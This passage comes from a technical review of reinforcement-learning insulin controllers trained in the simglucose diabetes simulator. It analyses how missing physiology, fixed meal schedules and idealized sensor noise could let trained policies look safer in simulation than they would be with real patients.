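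A policy also needs a rough estimate of the time to anticipate a meal, and this one has no clock, only the last four hours of glucose and insulin. On the regular schedule, that could be enough for lunch. Shortly before noon, the insulin given after breakfast is about to drop out of the history, so its position there indicates how long ago breakfast was. Dinner is harder to anticipate because by 17:30 the history contains only the end of the response to lunch. Breakfast should be close to impossible, because glucose has settled by thirteen hours after dinner and the simulated patient responds to insulin identically at every hour, so a flat trace at 6:30 looks the same as one at 3:00.

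Whether the policy trained on these schedules also matters. Fox and colleagues write that they "evaluated" both controllers on the three variations and don't mention training new policies. If they reused the policy from the main experiment, it had trained on meals that varied by about an hour around the same average times. It could have learned those averages and would then perform best on the most regular schedule, but it could not have adapted to the regular schedule itself. If they trained new policies, a learned schedule is a more natural explanation.

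Finally, the experiment used one virtual patient, Adult 1, who was also one of the three on whom the researchers tuned the network. It shows that the policy does better when meals are regular, but is weak evidence that the policy predicts when they will come.

A direct check would be to look at the insulin given in the half hour before each meal. A policy that only reacts to glucose would not raise the dose at 11:40 if glucose were steady, so extra insulin at that time would be anticipation of lunch, whether or not lunch followed.

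### Insulin in the hour after a meal

Fox and colleagues did measure insulin after meals, and they found that the policy reacts quickly. Its doses peak about 30 minutes after a meal, compared with roughly 60 for PID, and it delivers most of the post-meal insulin within an hour, while PID takes more than 90 minutes. The policy gives 54.7% of the day's insulin in the hour after meals, compared with 48.5% for the basal-bolus rule and 47.3% for PID with meal boluses, although both of those receive the carbohydrate count. The generator produces an average of 3.75 meals and snacks a day, so insulin delivered at a constant rate would put only about 16% of the total in those hours.

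The peak at 30 minutes suggests that the policy recognizes meals quickly from the rise in glucose. This doesn't depend on the hour, so it should still work when lunch is late. But it may depend on another feature of M, which is that food is almost the only thing in the simulator that makes glucose climb quickly. If every steep rise in training is a meal, a large immediate dose is always right. Real glucose also rises with stress and illness, and then there would be no carbohydrate for the same dose to cover. This is conjecture, because the 54.7% doesn't show how the policy would respond to a rise without food.

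### Training on the same days over and over

Meals can also repeat if a program uses the same random seed at every reset, because it then generates the same random numbers. Fox and colleagues normally drew a new seed at each reset. To measure how much this mattered, they also trained policies with one fixed seed on seven patients whose glucose was hard to control. Catastrophic failures in testing rose from 0.15% of runs to 2.05%. If the test had the usual 300 runs per patient, that is about 43 failures instead of 3.

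This is the clearest experimental result on repeated conditions, but it is weaker evidence about meals because the seed sets both the meal times and the sensor errors, so the policies may have adapted to a repeated sequence of sensor errors. One patient, Adult 9, accounts for much of the increase and had the highest failure rate in every experiment. The paper also doesn't give the scores that the fixed-seed policies earned on their own repeated days. Without those scores, we can't tell whether the policies exploited the repetition, which would have produced unusually high scores, or saw too little variety to generalize, which would have produced ordinary ones.

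Early versions of simglucose could produce the same situation by accident. In a report from the program's issue page, copied by Lightrun as *Environment creates the same scenario between resets*, a user reset the environment twice and got a first reading of 126.63092222821054 mg/dL both times. Changing the seed made no difference, and only building a new environment gave the user a new episode. The maintainer announced a fix on 28 December 2020, and Ecosyste.ms lists the report as issue 10, now closed.

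Anyone who trained a policy through this interface before the fix and relied on resets for variety may have trained it on a single episode replayed thousands of times. A paper about that policy could still accurately describe the meal generator as random. Fox and colleagues finished their study before the fix, but their test runs differ visibly from seed to seed, so the fault doesn't seem to have affected them.

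### Insulin for a meal that never comes

Suppose a policy has learned that Adult 1 eats at noon and gives two units shortly before. That is a modest dose, enough for about 20 grams of carbohydrate. Today Adult 1 works through lunch. One unit lowers this patient's glucose by about 35.7 mg/dL, so from a starting level of 120 the linear rule gives

120 − 2 × 35.7 ≈ 49 mg/dL

which is well into hypoglycemia, and below the 54 mg/dL that Hettiarachchi and colleagues use as the limit for severe hypoglycemia.

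The rule is crude because it assumes that every unit lowers glucose by the same amount at any level. It would put the same patient at minus 42 after a full bolus for a 45-gram breakfast, which is impossible. It also ignores the hours the drop would take, during which the controller can withhold basal insulin. Adult 1 needs about 50 units a day, and if a little under half of that is basal, stopping the pump withholds roughly one unit an hour. Stopping for two hours could make up for the two units, though the reduction takes effect later than the dose. The real low would probably be milder than 49. However, simglucose makes lows too mild because it lacks the 2013 revision, so a simulated test of this example could make it look too safe.

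No published experiment on simglucose has caught a trained policy doing this. But it is easy to work out when training would encourage it. Say that insulin before lunch saves g points of risk if lunch comes and costs l points if it doesn't, and that lunch comes with probability p. Dosing early then pays whenever

l / g < p / (1 − p)

In Fox and colleagues' generator, lunch has a 95% chance of happening, so early insulin raises expected reward as long as a missed lunch loses less than 19 times the reward an ordinary lunch gains. For a person who skips lunch one day in five, the limit is 4 times. With a fixed schedule, p is 1, so the right-hand side is infinite and the policy never loses reward to a missed lunch, however dangerous the dose would be. A false M could therefore produce bad doses even with a perfect reward and perfect physiology.

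The same arithmetic suggests that the main policies of Fox and colleagues had some protection. Each policy's 16.5 simulated years included about 300 days without lunch. Lunch could also come as late as 14:00, so insulin given at 11:40 would often have been too early.

### When routine is worth learning

Fox and colleagues reasonably present adaptation to regular meals as an advantage of reinforcement learning. Many people eat at about the same time every day, and because insulin acts slowly, they take it before eating. In the reference treatment of Hettiarachchi and colleagues, the bolus is given 20 minutes before the meal.

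A person who takes insulin before lunch knows that lunch is coming, but in these experiments a policy without meal announcements can only anticipate lunch based on how often it occurred in the simulator. This is useful if the simulated frequency matches the person's own habits, including on days when the routine breaks down. That person's records would be a reasonable basis for the simulated meal schedule, unlike a schedule that a researcher wrote for 30 virtual patients.

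The size of the early dose also matters. A policy that hedges gives a dose the patient can survive without eating, waits for glucose to rise, and then gives the rest. If glucose hasn't risen by 12:30, it cuts basal insulin. A policy that relies on the schedule gives most of the bolus in advance, so it has little left to withhold. The two could score nearly the same on days when meals arrive on schedule. To tell them apart, a researcher could remove or delay single meals and compare the drop in each policy's score with that of a reference controller.

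Some recent designs give the policy more information about time. *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a simplified version of simglucose's Adult 1 whose state includes the time of day and the carbohydrate still in the gut, which no sensor can measure. A policy in such a model can tie doses to the time of day without inferring it.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and gives the policy a countdown to the next scheduled meal, up to three hours ahead, and the meal's size. A separate signal marks the period 15 to 30 minutes before the meal, when early insulin makes sense. Each run uses a new schedule, so memorizing one doesn't help. The policy depends on the announcement instead, which is easier to correct because someone who decides to skip lunch can delete it from the plan, though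 the danger remains if they forget.

### Tests with misreported, late and skipped meals

Several later studies deliberately perturb the meals. Emerson and colleagues inflated all carbohydrate counts by 20% and 40%. Their policies control only basal insulin, while a fixed rule sets the meal boluses, so inflated counts lead to too much insulin at every meal. At 40%, time below 70 mg/dL was 0.6 percentage points lower with their best policy than with PID. This is encouraging for safety, but the error always goes in the same direction, and a policy that learned to offset it would give too little basal insulin to someone who counts correctly.

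When Hettiarachchi and colleagues added counting errors to their reference treatment, time in range for virtual adults fell from 71.0% to 69.8%. Their learned policy, which needs no counts, reached 72.7%, so the counting errors account for more than a third of its 2.9-point lead over the reference treatment with errors.

Emerson and colleagues raised the standard deviation of meal times from 0 to 30 and then 60 minutes, and they conclude that their method copes with irregular meals. Fox and colleagues used the 60-minute setting as their ordinary training condition. Emerson's policy also receives an estimate of how much carbohydrate is still active, and the bolus is given with the meal, even when the meal is late. The test therefore provides little evidence about controllers that must infer when meals occur.

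*MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (2020) changes the diet between training and testing. The policy learned by copying a model predictive controller. In the test, snacks are larger and more frequent, each with an 80% chance of occurring and 15 to 30 grams of carbohydrate. The study reports that the policy's control carries over to this diet. But extra food mostly raises glucose, and all three main meals still arrive every day, so the test would not expose a policy that gave insulin early in anticipation of lunch.

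Skipped meals would expose a controller that relies on predictable meals, but the available tests weaken or omit this check. In *A dual mode adaptive basal-bolus advisor based on reinforcement learning*, a virtual patient who skips a meal also skips the bolus. This is realistic for someone who injects by hand, but it leaves no mealtime insulin without food. Hettiarachchi and colleagues gave each meal a 5% chance of being missed in training, but tested on a single fixed day so that others could compare results. That day has meals at 8:00, 13:00 and 20:00, each exactly in the middle of its training window. The 1,500 test runs per patient vary the starting glucose and the noise but never the meals, so none includes a skipped meal. Glucose still left the sensor's range of 39 to 600 mg/dL in 1.6% of the adults' runs.

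## Exercise, daily rhythms and other physiology the simulator leaves out

The glucose model gives each virtual patient a fixed response to insulin, so a unit has the same effect at 4:00 as at 16:00, and the same effect during a run as at rest. In real people, the response changes with exercise, time of day and illness. A better meal generator would not add these changes, because it would only improve the model's inputs. A policy that trains for 16.5 simulated years on a constant response gains nothing by allowing for changes in that response.

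### The constants in the uptake equation

Insulin lowers glucose partly by making muscle and fat take up more of it. Dalla Man and colleagues give the 2008 version's equation for this uptake:

U = [V_m0 + V_mx · X] · G_t / (K_m0 + G_t)

Here G_t is the glucose in the tissues and X is insulin's action on them, which follows the insulin level in the blood with a delay. V_m0 is the uptake capacity at the basal insulin level, V_mx sets how much capacity insulin adds, and K_m0 is the amount of tissue glucose at which uptake reaches half its capacity. G_t and X change during a run, but each virtual patient's V_m0, V_mx and K_m0 stay fixed, as do the delay in insulin's action and k_p3, the strength with which insulin suppresses the liver's glucose production. V_mx matters most here because it is closest to what doctors call insulin sensitivity, which is far from constant in people.

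The simulator's parameter values have a weak basis. When its makers built the 2008 version, they had reliable parameter distributions only for adults without diabetes. They kept the variation between people from those data but shifted the averages, for instance by assuming that children are more sensitive to insulin and adolescents less. The random draws could also produce physiologically implausible patients, so the 2013 version added filters to reject them.

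Dalla Man and colleagues wrote that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator, which have constant parameters, are valid for a single meal only, and that results for several meals "would not be realistic". Only the 2017 version covers a full day. Fox and colleagues' ten-day test runs each contain about 37 meals and snacks.

### A correction dose before a run

Suppose Adult 1's glucose is 160 mg/dL and a policy gives two units of insulin. At 35.7 mg/dL per unit, glucose falls by 71, to 89. If Adult 1 goes for a run after the dose and insulin sensitivity rises by half, the same two units lower glucose by 107, to 53. Simglucose doesn't model exercise, so it can produce only the first outcome.

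This arithmetic assumes that insulin sensitivity stays high for as long as the insulin acts, which overstates the effect of a short run. It also ignores the glucose that working muscles take up without insulin, which understates the effect.

Whether training would encourage the correction dose depends on the reward. The usual clinical risk index falls from 4.3 at 160 mg/dL to 1.9 at 89, so minimizing it favors the dose. The Magni risk, which Fox and colleagues chose, rises from 0.9 to 9.3 over the same drop because its minimum is near 139, so minimizing it favors leaving glucose at 160. A cautious reward can therefore supply some of the safety margin that a policy would not learn from a simulator without exercise.

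*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* (Scharbarg, Greck and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways that exercise lowers glucose. Increased blood flow carries more insulin to the muscles, insulin receptors become more sensitive, and muscle contraction itself makes cells take up glucose. In the 2008 equation, the first two would raise V_mx. The third needs a new term that doesn't depend on X, because it works without extra insulin. A controller can't fully prevent the resulting fall in glucose by stopping the pump, so doctors advise people to cut basal insulin at least 20 minutes before exercise and to start with glucose near 180 mg/dL. Sprinting and weightlifting can instead raise glucose.

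Scharbarg and colleagues also fitted their own model to data from a 50-year-old man training for a triathlon. In that model, one unit of insulin has the same effect as exercise for which heart rate in beats per minute times duration in minutes equals 868. If heart rate is measured from its resting level, 45 minutes at 60 beats per minute above rest is equivalent to about three units. Data from one athlete are weak evidence for a general figure, but they show how large the effect missing from the simulator can be.

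### Exercise in the Oregon simulator

The simulator of Resalat and colleagues, from Oregon Health and Science University, includes aerobic exercise and is open source. During exercise, it multiplies two of its three insulin sensitivity factors by

(1 + Γ · A / 35) · (1 + 2.4 · A)

where A is the fraction of muscle mass at work and Γ is the glucose uptake of the working muscles in mg per minute. Γ approaches its final level with a time constant of 30 minutes. At 60% of a person's maximum oxygen consumption, that level is about 85.

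Resalat and colleagues set A to 0.5 for everyone. After 45 minutes of exercise, Γ is about 66 and the two sensitivity factors are 4.3 times their resting values. Earlier work on two-legged exercise reported an A of about 0.25, which lowers the multiplier to 2.4. Insulin's effect grows more slowly than the multiplier because the model applies a delay of 17 minutes to one factor and 167 minutes to the other. Even so, the uncertain value of A would partly determine how cautiously a policy trained in this simulator doses insulin around exercise.

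The liver equation also looks wrong as printed. Exercise makes the liver release more glucose, but the equation applies its exercise multiplier to the factor by which insulin suppresses that release. The simulated liver therefore releases less glucose, which would exaggerate the fall in blood glucose.

To validate the simulator, Resalat and colleagues used a 3.5-day trial in which a controller managed insulin for 20 adults with type 1 diabetes. They matched each person with a virtual patient of similar weight and daily insulin use, then gave the virtual patients the same meals, exercise and controller. The next table gives the results for the version without glucagon.

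| Measure | Real patients | Virtual patients | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 74.3% | 78.1% | 8.4 points |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 2.8% | 3.4% | 2.0 points |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 22.9% | 18.4% | 9.6 points |

None of the differences between the two groups is statistically significant, but with only 20 people this is weak evidence that the groups agree. The individual errors are large, especially below 70 mg/dL, where the average error is more than half of the quantity itself. Participants exercised for 45 minutes on each of the first and fourth days, less than 2% of the 84-hour trial, so the exercise equations could be badly off without changing these percentages much.

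### Dawn, good days and bad days

In many people with type 1 diabetes, the liver releases extra glucose in the early morning. The 2008 version of the simulator leaves this out, so a flat basal rate that holds glucose steady at 3:00 also holds it steady at 7:00 and looks safe overnight. In a person who has this early-morning release, the same rate lets glucose rise before breakfast, while a rate high enough for 7:00 is too high at 3:00 and can cause hypoglycemia during sleep.

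There are two common ways to add the morning rise in glucose to the simulator. The 2017 version adds glucose production by the liver in the early morning, as *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* describes. *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, a study of a learned insulin controller, instead lowers insulin sensitivity by 25% between 4:00 and 8:00. A policy would learn different doses from each. With sensitivity down by a quarter, a correction has to be a third larger to have the same effect. If the real cause is extra glucose and insulin works normally, a policy that learned the larger correction would overdose by a third every morning.

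Insulin sensitivity also changes from day to day. In the 2017 version, each virtual patient's sensitivity follows a daily curve through separate values for breakfast, lunch and dinner, and each day the simulator multiplies those values by random factors with a standard deviation of 20%. The two-unit correction from 160 mg/dL always ends at 89 if sensitivity is constant, but with the random factors it would end below 70 about one time in ten, counting only the correction itself. Simulating constant sensitivity therefore makes precise, aggressive corrections look safe.

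The missing variation may also have influenced the controller's design. Fox and colleagues chose a four-hour history because their policies performed well with it in the simulator. When a simulated patient's insulin sensitivity never changes, yesterday's glucose readings offer little information about today's response to insulin. With a real patient, a controller could use those readings to detect a recent increase in sensitivity.

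How insulin sensitivity varies over the day is uncertain. In *Circadian variability of insulin sensitivity*, Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues gave 20 people identical meals three times a day and found that sensitivity was lower at breakfast, though not significantly. Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli (2016) later fitted the simulator to individual patients in *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* and found that sensitivity varied in each person but followed no specific pattern.

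Other researchers vary insulin sensitivity with a sine wave. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints for a Hybrid Artificial Pancreas* varies V_mx and k_p3 by ±30% over 24 hours, and Resalat and colleagues do the same with their sensitivity factors. This is better than keeping sensitivity constant, but a perfectly regular wave is another simulator artifact. If the wave keeps the same timing throughout training, a policy with access to the time of day could learn to give more insulin at the resistant hours, just as it could learn to anticipate a fixed lunch. Starting the wave at a new random hour in each run would prevent the policy from memorizing the timing.

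Some researchers deliberately leave out daily variation in insulin sensitivity. In *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* (2022), Olçomendy, Cassany and colleagues used the latest commercial version of the simulator, in which sensitivity doesn't change over the day. They acknowledged that this limits what simulations with several meals can show, but didn't want to alter a model that the FDA had accepted.

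### Illness and stress

Unlike ordinary daily variation, illness can shift insulin needs in the same direction for days. In a simulator that leaves out illness, doses that worked last week always look safe this week. *Multivariate learning framework for long‐term adaptation in the artificial pancreas* adds illness to the UVA/Padova model. A healthy virtual patient has a 5% chance of falling ill for up to five days, and the controller receives no warning. Half of the illnesses raise the parameters for insulin sensitivity and the dawn rise by 50%, and the other half lower them by 100%. Taken literally, a 100% reduction removes insulin sensitivity altogether, so these figures make more sense as a harsh test than as a description of typical illness.

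The omission of stress is harder to fix. Olçomendy and colleagues list stress among the factors that change a person's insulin needs, and Scharbarg and colleagues suggest that a model like theirs could take it as an input, but neither group simulates it. Simglucose also leaves stress out, so a controller that treats every steep glucose rise as a meal looks safe in simulation.

### What is in the meal

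Simglucose describes a meal only by its grams of carbohydrate, so 60 grams from fruit juice and 60 grams from pizza produce the same glucose curve. In the UVA/Padova equations, how fast the stomach empties depends on how much of that carbohydrate is left, not on fat or protein. In people, fat slows stomach emptying, so a full bolus at the start of a fatty meal can cause low glucose at first and high glucose hours later.

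The simulator treats all carbohydrate alike, which makes fast, complete boluses look safe. Fox and colleagues' policies deliver most of their post-meal insulin within an hour, and that timing suits such a simulator. Nobody has tested whether the policies would learn to spread the dose out if some meals were absorbed slowly.

*Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm* partly accounts for the missing physiology by shifting the absorption of food and insulin by up to 30% after each meal. Even the 2017 version of the simulator handles fat and protein only in a limited way, according to Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*.

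### Insulin's effect at low glucose

The 2008 uptake equation has a built-in brake. As tissue glucose G_t falls, the fraction G_t / (K_m0 + G_t) falls with it, so the same insulin removes less and less glucose. Experiments in people with type 1 diabetes suggested that insulin's action instead grows stronger as glucose drops. The 2013 version therefore changed the equation to

U = [V_m0 + V_mx · X · (1 + r₁ · risk)] · G_t / (K_m0 + G_t)

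The risk term is zero when glucose is at or above the patient's basal level. It grows as glucose falls below that level and stops growing at 60 mg/dL. The constant r₁ sets the size of the effect and differs between patients. The makers also lowered the average basal level from 140 to 120 mg/dL, in line with the targets in their clinical trials. This matters because insulin now starts to gain strength at a lower glucose level.

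Dalla Man and colleagues checked the idea on 32 people, whose glucose they lowered to 50 mg/dL at about 1 mg/dL per minute. They fitted a simpler model to the readings down to 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, as they had expected, because that model left out the body's defenses against hypoglycemia. But an exaggerated insulin effect would also have made the predictions too low, so the test could have detected an effect that was much too weak but not one that was too strong.

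Glucagon, the other 2013 addition, instead raises blood glucose by making the liver release it. High insulin levels and many years of diabetes both weaken the glucagon response. Together, the two changes made lows more frequent, and according to Resalat and colleagues, the 2013 version significantly overestimated the time patients spend in hypoglycemia.

In simglucose, the 2008 equation makes it look safe to aim for a glucose level close to 70 mg/dL, because a slightly excessive insulin dose causes only a mild low. With the 2013 equation, the same dose would have a stronger effect as glucose fell.

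### Nobody eats sugar

When their glucose drops too low, people with type 1 diabetes usually notice or are alerted by a sensor alarm, and they eat sugar. The simulated patients in Fox and colleagues' experiments never eat sugar to correct low glucose, and their levels can fall to 10 mg/dL before the run ends.

Leaving out the sugar a patient would eat to treat a low often makes a policy look worse than it is. For Adult 1, 15 grams of sugar raise glucose by about 54 mg/dL, which would bring a reading of 60 to about 114 within the hour. In the simulation, the low continues until the insulin wears off, and every minute of it counts against the policy. Fox and colleagues call the catastrophic failures in their simulations serious but manageable because a real patient would eat. The lack of sugar also pushes the policy toward caution during training.

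Leaving out the sugar people eat to treat lows can also make a policy look better. Sugar raises glucose quickly, and a policy without meal announcements may mistake the rise for a meal and give a bolus. Glucose would then fall again, the person would eat more sugar, and the cycle could repeat all evening. Fox and colleagues' policy reacts quickly to rising glucose, so it might be prone to this, but the simulation never creates the situation. The simulation also understates the danger of very deep lows. A simulated patient can drop to 12 mg/dL, a level at which a real person would be unconscious or dead, and recover with no lasting effects, and the run doesn't count as a catastrophic failure.

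The bias runs in both directions, so adding a few points to the score can't correct it. The 2008 version's weak insulin effect at low glucose makes lows too mild, while the missing sugar makes them last too long. The two errors affect different parts of the same episode, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

Adding sugar to the simulator is easy, but it can introduce another artifact. In the Oregon simulator, virtual patients eat ten minutes after glucose drops below 70. A policy trained on these patients could learn to give too much insulin and rely on the food to correct it, which would fail if a real person slept through the alarm. A safer design would delay the sugar by a random amount, sometimes omit it, and penalize the policy each time the patient has to eat.

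### Training without exercise, testing with it

The direct test of simulator exploitation would be to train a policy in a simulator without exercise or daily variation and then add them. No published experiment of this kind has turned up, though one may exist. *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine* comes close. It ran a fixed insulin treatment for four days with constant insulin sensitivity, then repeated the run with the morning drop in sensitivity described above and a rise of up to 33% during evening exercise, three days a week. That comparison measures how much harder the new conditions are for a treatment that involves no learning, so it does not test whether a trained policy exploits the simulator.

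In simglucose, a researcher could simulate exercise by raising V_mx by 50% at random times on some days and letting it return to normal over four hours. They could train one set of policies with this change and another without it, using the same reward, then test every policy and a basal-bolus rule on days with and without exercise. If exercise reduced performance much more for the policies trained without it than for the rule, those policies would depend in some way on exercise being absent.

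Testing both groups on days without exercise would show whether the policies trained without it had exploited the omission or were only unprepared for exercise. Suppose the policies trained with exercise average 150 mg/dL on those days and the others average 135. If the reward favors 135, part of the second group's simulated score comes from the missing exercise. If both groups dose alike on those days, the second group was only unprepared. The same test works for the dawn rise and for changes between days, but each needs its own run, because if a policy fails when everything changes at once, we can't tell which omission it relied on.

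## Idealized sensor noise and insulin delivery

A policy can also exploit flaws in the simulated sensor and pump, even if the simulated body is perfect. Users of simglucose pick both devices by brand name, such as the Dexcom sensor and Insulet pump in Xie's examples, but the simulated sensor never misses a reading and the simulated pump never gets blocked. *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* (2020), which combines the UVA/Padova equations with a neural network, describes the UVA/Padova simulator as faithful to the physiology but not designed for the noise and missing observations in real sensor, pump and meal records.

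### The parts of a sensor error

A CGM reading can be wrong because glucose under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood, because the sensor converts its electrical signal inaccurately, or because of random noise. Vettoretti, Battocchio and colleagues (2019), in *Development of an Error Model for a Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor*, estimated all three for the Dexcom G6, which people wear for ten days without calibrating it. They compared the readings of 79 sensors with laboratory blood measurements from three 12-hour clinic sessions. Their model first delays blood glucose, BG, to get tissue glucose, IG:

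τ · dIG/dt = BG − IG

The reading t days after insertion is then

reading = (a₀ + a₁t + a₂t²) · IG + b₀ + v

where the bracket and b₀ are the calibration error and v is the random noise.

The median lag τ was 3.8 minutes. With that lag, if blood glucose falls steadily by 2 mg/dL per minute, tissue glucose will be about 8 mg/dL higher than blood glucose. *Modeling the Error of the Medtronic Paradigm Veo Enlite Glucose Sensor* (Biagi, Ramkissoon and colleagues, 2017) found a mean lag of 9.4 minutes for a different sensor, which would make the same error about 19 mg/dL. Simglucose also simulates a lag, but it is fixed for each virtual patient, whereas in the G6 model the lag can change with each new sensor.

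Calibration error contributed more to the total sensor error than lag or noise did in the study by Biagi and colleagues. The median G6 sensor had a gain a₀ of 0.95 and an offset b₀ of about 6 mg/dL, which nearly cancel at normal glucose levels. But a sensor at the upper quartile of both, with a gain of 1.03 and an offset of 10.5 mg/dL, would show 72 mg/dL when tissue glucose was 60, so the controller would receive a normal reading while the person was hypoglycemic. This error can persist for days, and it drifts up on some sensors and down on others.

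The random noise is correlated in time, so a reading that is too high will probably be followed by another. With the median G6 values, the noise in successive five-minute readings follows

v[n] = 1.30 · v[n−1] − 0.42 · v[n−2] + w[n]

where w is a fresh random error with a standard deviation of 3.2 mg/dL. Because the equation uses two earlier values, false trends can build. If the error goes from 0 to 5 mg/dL in one step, its expected next value is 6.5.

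Earlier models were simpler. Breton and Kovatchev's, from 2008, has a fixed lag and noise that depends on only one earlier value:

v[n] = φ · v[n−1] + w[n]

In *Modeling the Error of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor Data*, Facchinetti, Sparacino and Cobelli (2010) called this work pioneering but concluded from simulations that nobody had yet characterized sensor error correctly. Facchinetti's group later added a calibration error that changes over time.

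| Model | Lag | Calibration error | Random noise depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breton and Kovatchev | fixed | none | one earlier value |
| Facchinetti's later models | differs between people | changes within 12-hour windows | two earlier values |
| Vettoretti and colleagues | differs between sensors | changes over ten days | two earlier values |

Simglucose appears to use Breton and Kovatchev's noise model, generating a new value every 15 minutes and interpolating smoothly between values. A new random seed changes the sequence of errors but not their statistics.

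### What a policy could learn from tidy noise

A policy trained for 16.5 simulated years can learn the statistics of one noise model very well. If the noise follows a smooth curve between 15-minute values, a network that sees four hours of readings could partly predict the next error from the last few and correct for it. That would be simulator exploitation, because the correction would work less well on a real sensor such as the G6, where each reading contains a new error that earlier readings can't predict.

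A policy that filters noise this well can rely on small slopes. Under the G6 equation, noise alone changes the reading over 15 minutes with a standard deviation of about 7.6 mg/dL. If the noise is normally distributed, it produces a false rise at least that large about one time in six. Extrapolated over two hours, that rise would reach 61 mg/dL, and Adult 1 would need 1.7 units of insulin to correct it. A sensible controller would not extrapolate that far from 15 minutes of data, but the example shows how much insulin can depend on whether a small slope is real.

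The missing calibration error could also make low targets look safe. A policy can average out random noise over many readings, and in simglucose the average is close to the true tissue glucose. Averaging doesn't correct the error in the G6 sensor that shows 72 when tissue glucose is 60. A policy that held the displayed value at 75 would keep tissue glucose at about 63, possibly for days. Nobody seems to have tested whether trained policies rely on noise or calibration in these ways, so all of this is conjecture from the equations.

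### When readings go missing

Vettoretti, Drecogna and colleagues (2023), in *A Markov Model of Gap Occurrence in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data*, studied gaps in G6 recordings from 167 adults and 212 children and adolescents. (The abstract's figure of 205 children is the number of recordings from young people kept for the analysis.) Gaps often occur because the sensor's software detects excessive noise or a spike and suppresses the reading. About 65% of the adult recordings and 45% of those from the younger group had no gaps. The most common gap length was 25 minutes in adults and 30 in the younger group, and the longest gaps lasted about 95 and 120 minutes, respectively.

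The simplest of their four models has two states, connected and disconnected. A connected sensor loses the next reading with probability α, and a disconnected one loses another with probability β. A gap then lasts exactly k readings with probability

β^(k−1) · (1 − β)

For adults, α is 0.000465 and β is 0.708, so the average gap lasts 3.4 readings, or 17 minutes. But the formula makes single missing readings the most common gap, which doesn't match the peak at 25 minutes. The model also spreads gaps evenly over sensors and days, while real gaps cluster on certain sensors and near the end of a sensor's life.

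The best model has six states. Four describe how long a gap has lasted, and the other two separate working sensors that have already had a gap from those that haven't. The probability of a new gap also depends on the day. An adult's sensor that hasn't had a gap has about a 1.7% chance of one on each day from the second to the eighth. A sensor that has already had a gap has about an 85% chance of another on day ten.

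The number of gaps per sensor differed significantly from the test data in 12 of the 100 simulated datasets, so the abstract's claim of no significant differences between simulated and real gaps is slightly too favorable. The model also leaves out permanent failures, although 133 of the trial's 488 sensors stopped working before their ten days were up.

A network that expects 48 readings needs a substitute for any that are missing. Suppose glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL per minute when a 25-minute gap begins, and the program repeats the last reading. By the end of the gap, glucose is 60 mg/dL, but the network's input is still 110 with a flat trend. A policy cannot learn from Simglucose that a flat trend may be wrong.

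Training without gaps in the sensor data is more likely to leave a policy unprepared for them than to let it exploit the simulator. At the adult rate, gaps take up only about 23 minutes in ten days, and a policy trained with them would encounter roughly 800 in 16.5 years. It might learn to handle them without changing how it doses the rest of the time.

Simulating sensor gaps by deleting readings at random makes the test too mild. *The Stationarity Bias* (2026) argues that random deletion mostly removes readings from calm stretches, where even simple methods can fill them in well. Real gaps can also depend on glucose. *GLU*, a software package for analyzing CGM data, gives the example of a swimmer whose sensor comes loose when glucose tends to be low.

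How a program represents missing glucose readings may also affect its performance. *GlucoFM* (2026), a general-purpose model for analyzing CGM recordings, performed better when its input marked which readings were missing than when researchers filled the gaps by interpolation and treated the interpolated values as measurements. GlucoFM doesn't dose insulin, but a dosing network could receive the same information.

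### A false low during sleep

Pressure on the sensor, for example from lying on it, can make the reading drop while blood glucose stays the same. The G6 error model leaves out this compression effect, and Vettoretti and colleagues suggest adding it, along with disconnections.

Imagine that Child 1 is asleep with a steady glucose of 110 mg/dL. The child rolls onto the sensor and the reading drops to 60. Half an hour later the child rolls back, and the reading returns to 110 within ten minutes. A controller that treats steep rises as meals might take this for 20 grams of carbohydrate and give 20/29, or about 0.69 units. At about 103 mg/dL per unit, the linear rule gives

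110 − 0.69 × 103 ≈ 39 mg/dL

The controller would probably have stopped basal insulin during the false low. Child 1 needs about 17 units of insulin a day. If half of that is basal, stopping it for half an hour withholds 0.18 units and raises the resulting glucose to about 58 mg/dL, which is still hypoglycemia in a sleeping child.

Simglucose doesn't simulate false lows, so a policy that doses for every steep rise never mistakenly doses for a sensor recovering from one. If training with false lows made policies wait for one more reading before giving a large dose, part of the original policies' score would have come from the simulator's reliable sensor.

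Adding such events to training data is not hard. *GlucoFM* got its best average results when its training data included artificial compression-like drops and blocks of missing readings, along with other distortions. But this result comes from analyzing recordings, where a false low can't lead to a dose.

### Adding errors from real records

Researchers can model sensor faults by learning them from patient data instead of writing equations. *Simulating Realistic Continuous Glucose Monitor Time Series By Data Augmentation* (2025) did this with four sets of CGM records, then added the learned errors and gaps to simulated glucose. One model predicts when a gap begins, another predicts how long it lasts, and a third predicts the error in each reading. The researchers then trained programs to forecast glucose and compared their errors on simulated and real data. The study cites an earlier comparison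 in which the forecasting error was about 9 mg/dL on simulated data and 21 mg/dL on real data.

With errors or gaps alone, the learned version came closer to real performance than Gaussian noise or random dropout in most cases. With both together, it was significantly closer on three of the four datasets. The exception was OhioT1DM, which has much less data to learn from. The learned version still didn't match real performance, so the study shows an improvement over common practice but not a realistic simulator.

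The share of readings missing in gaps of up to two hours also varied with the choice of records, from 0.3% to 7.4%, and was highest among people who built their own artificial pancreas systems. The two-state model for adult G6 users gives about 0.16%, so a policy trained with gaps at that rate would still encounter far fewer than these people did.

Where blood measurements are missing, the method learns sensor errors by treating a smoothed version of the CGM trace as the true glucose level. Smoothing can reveal spikes, but if the whole trace is 15 mg/dL too high, the smoothed trace is too. The method then misses calibration error, which was the largest part of the total error in the Enlite study.

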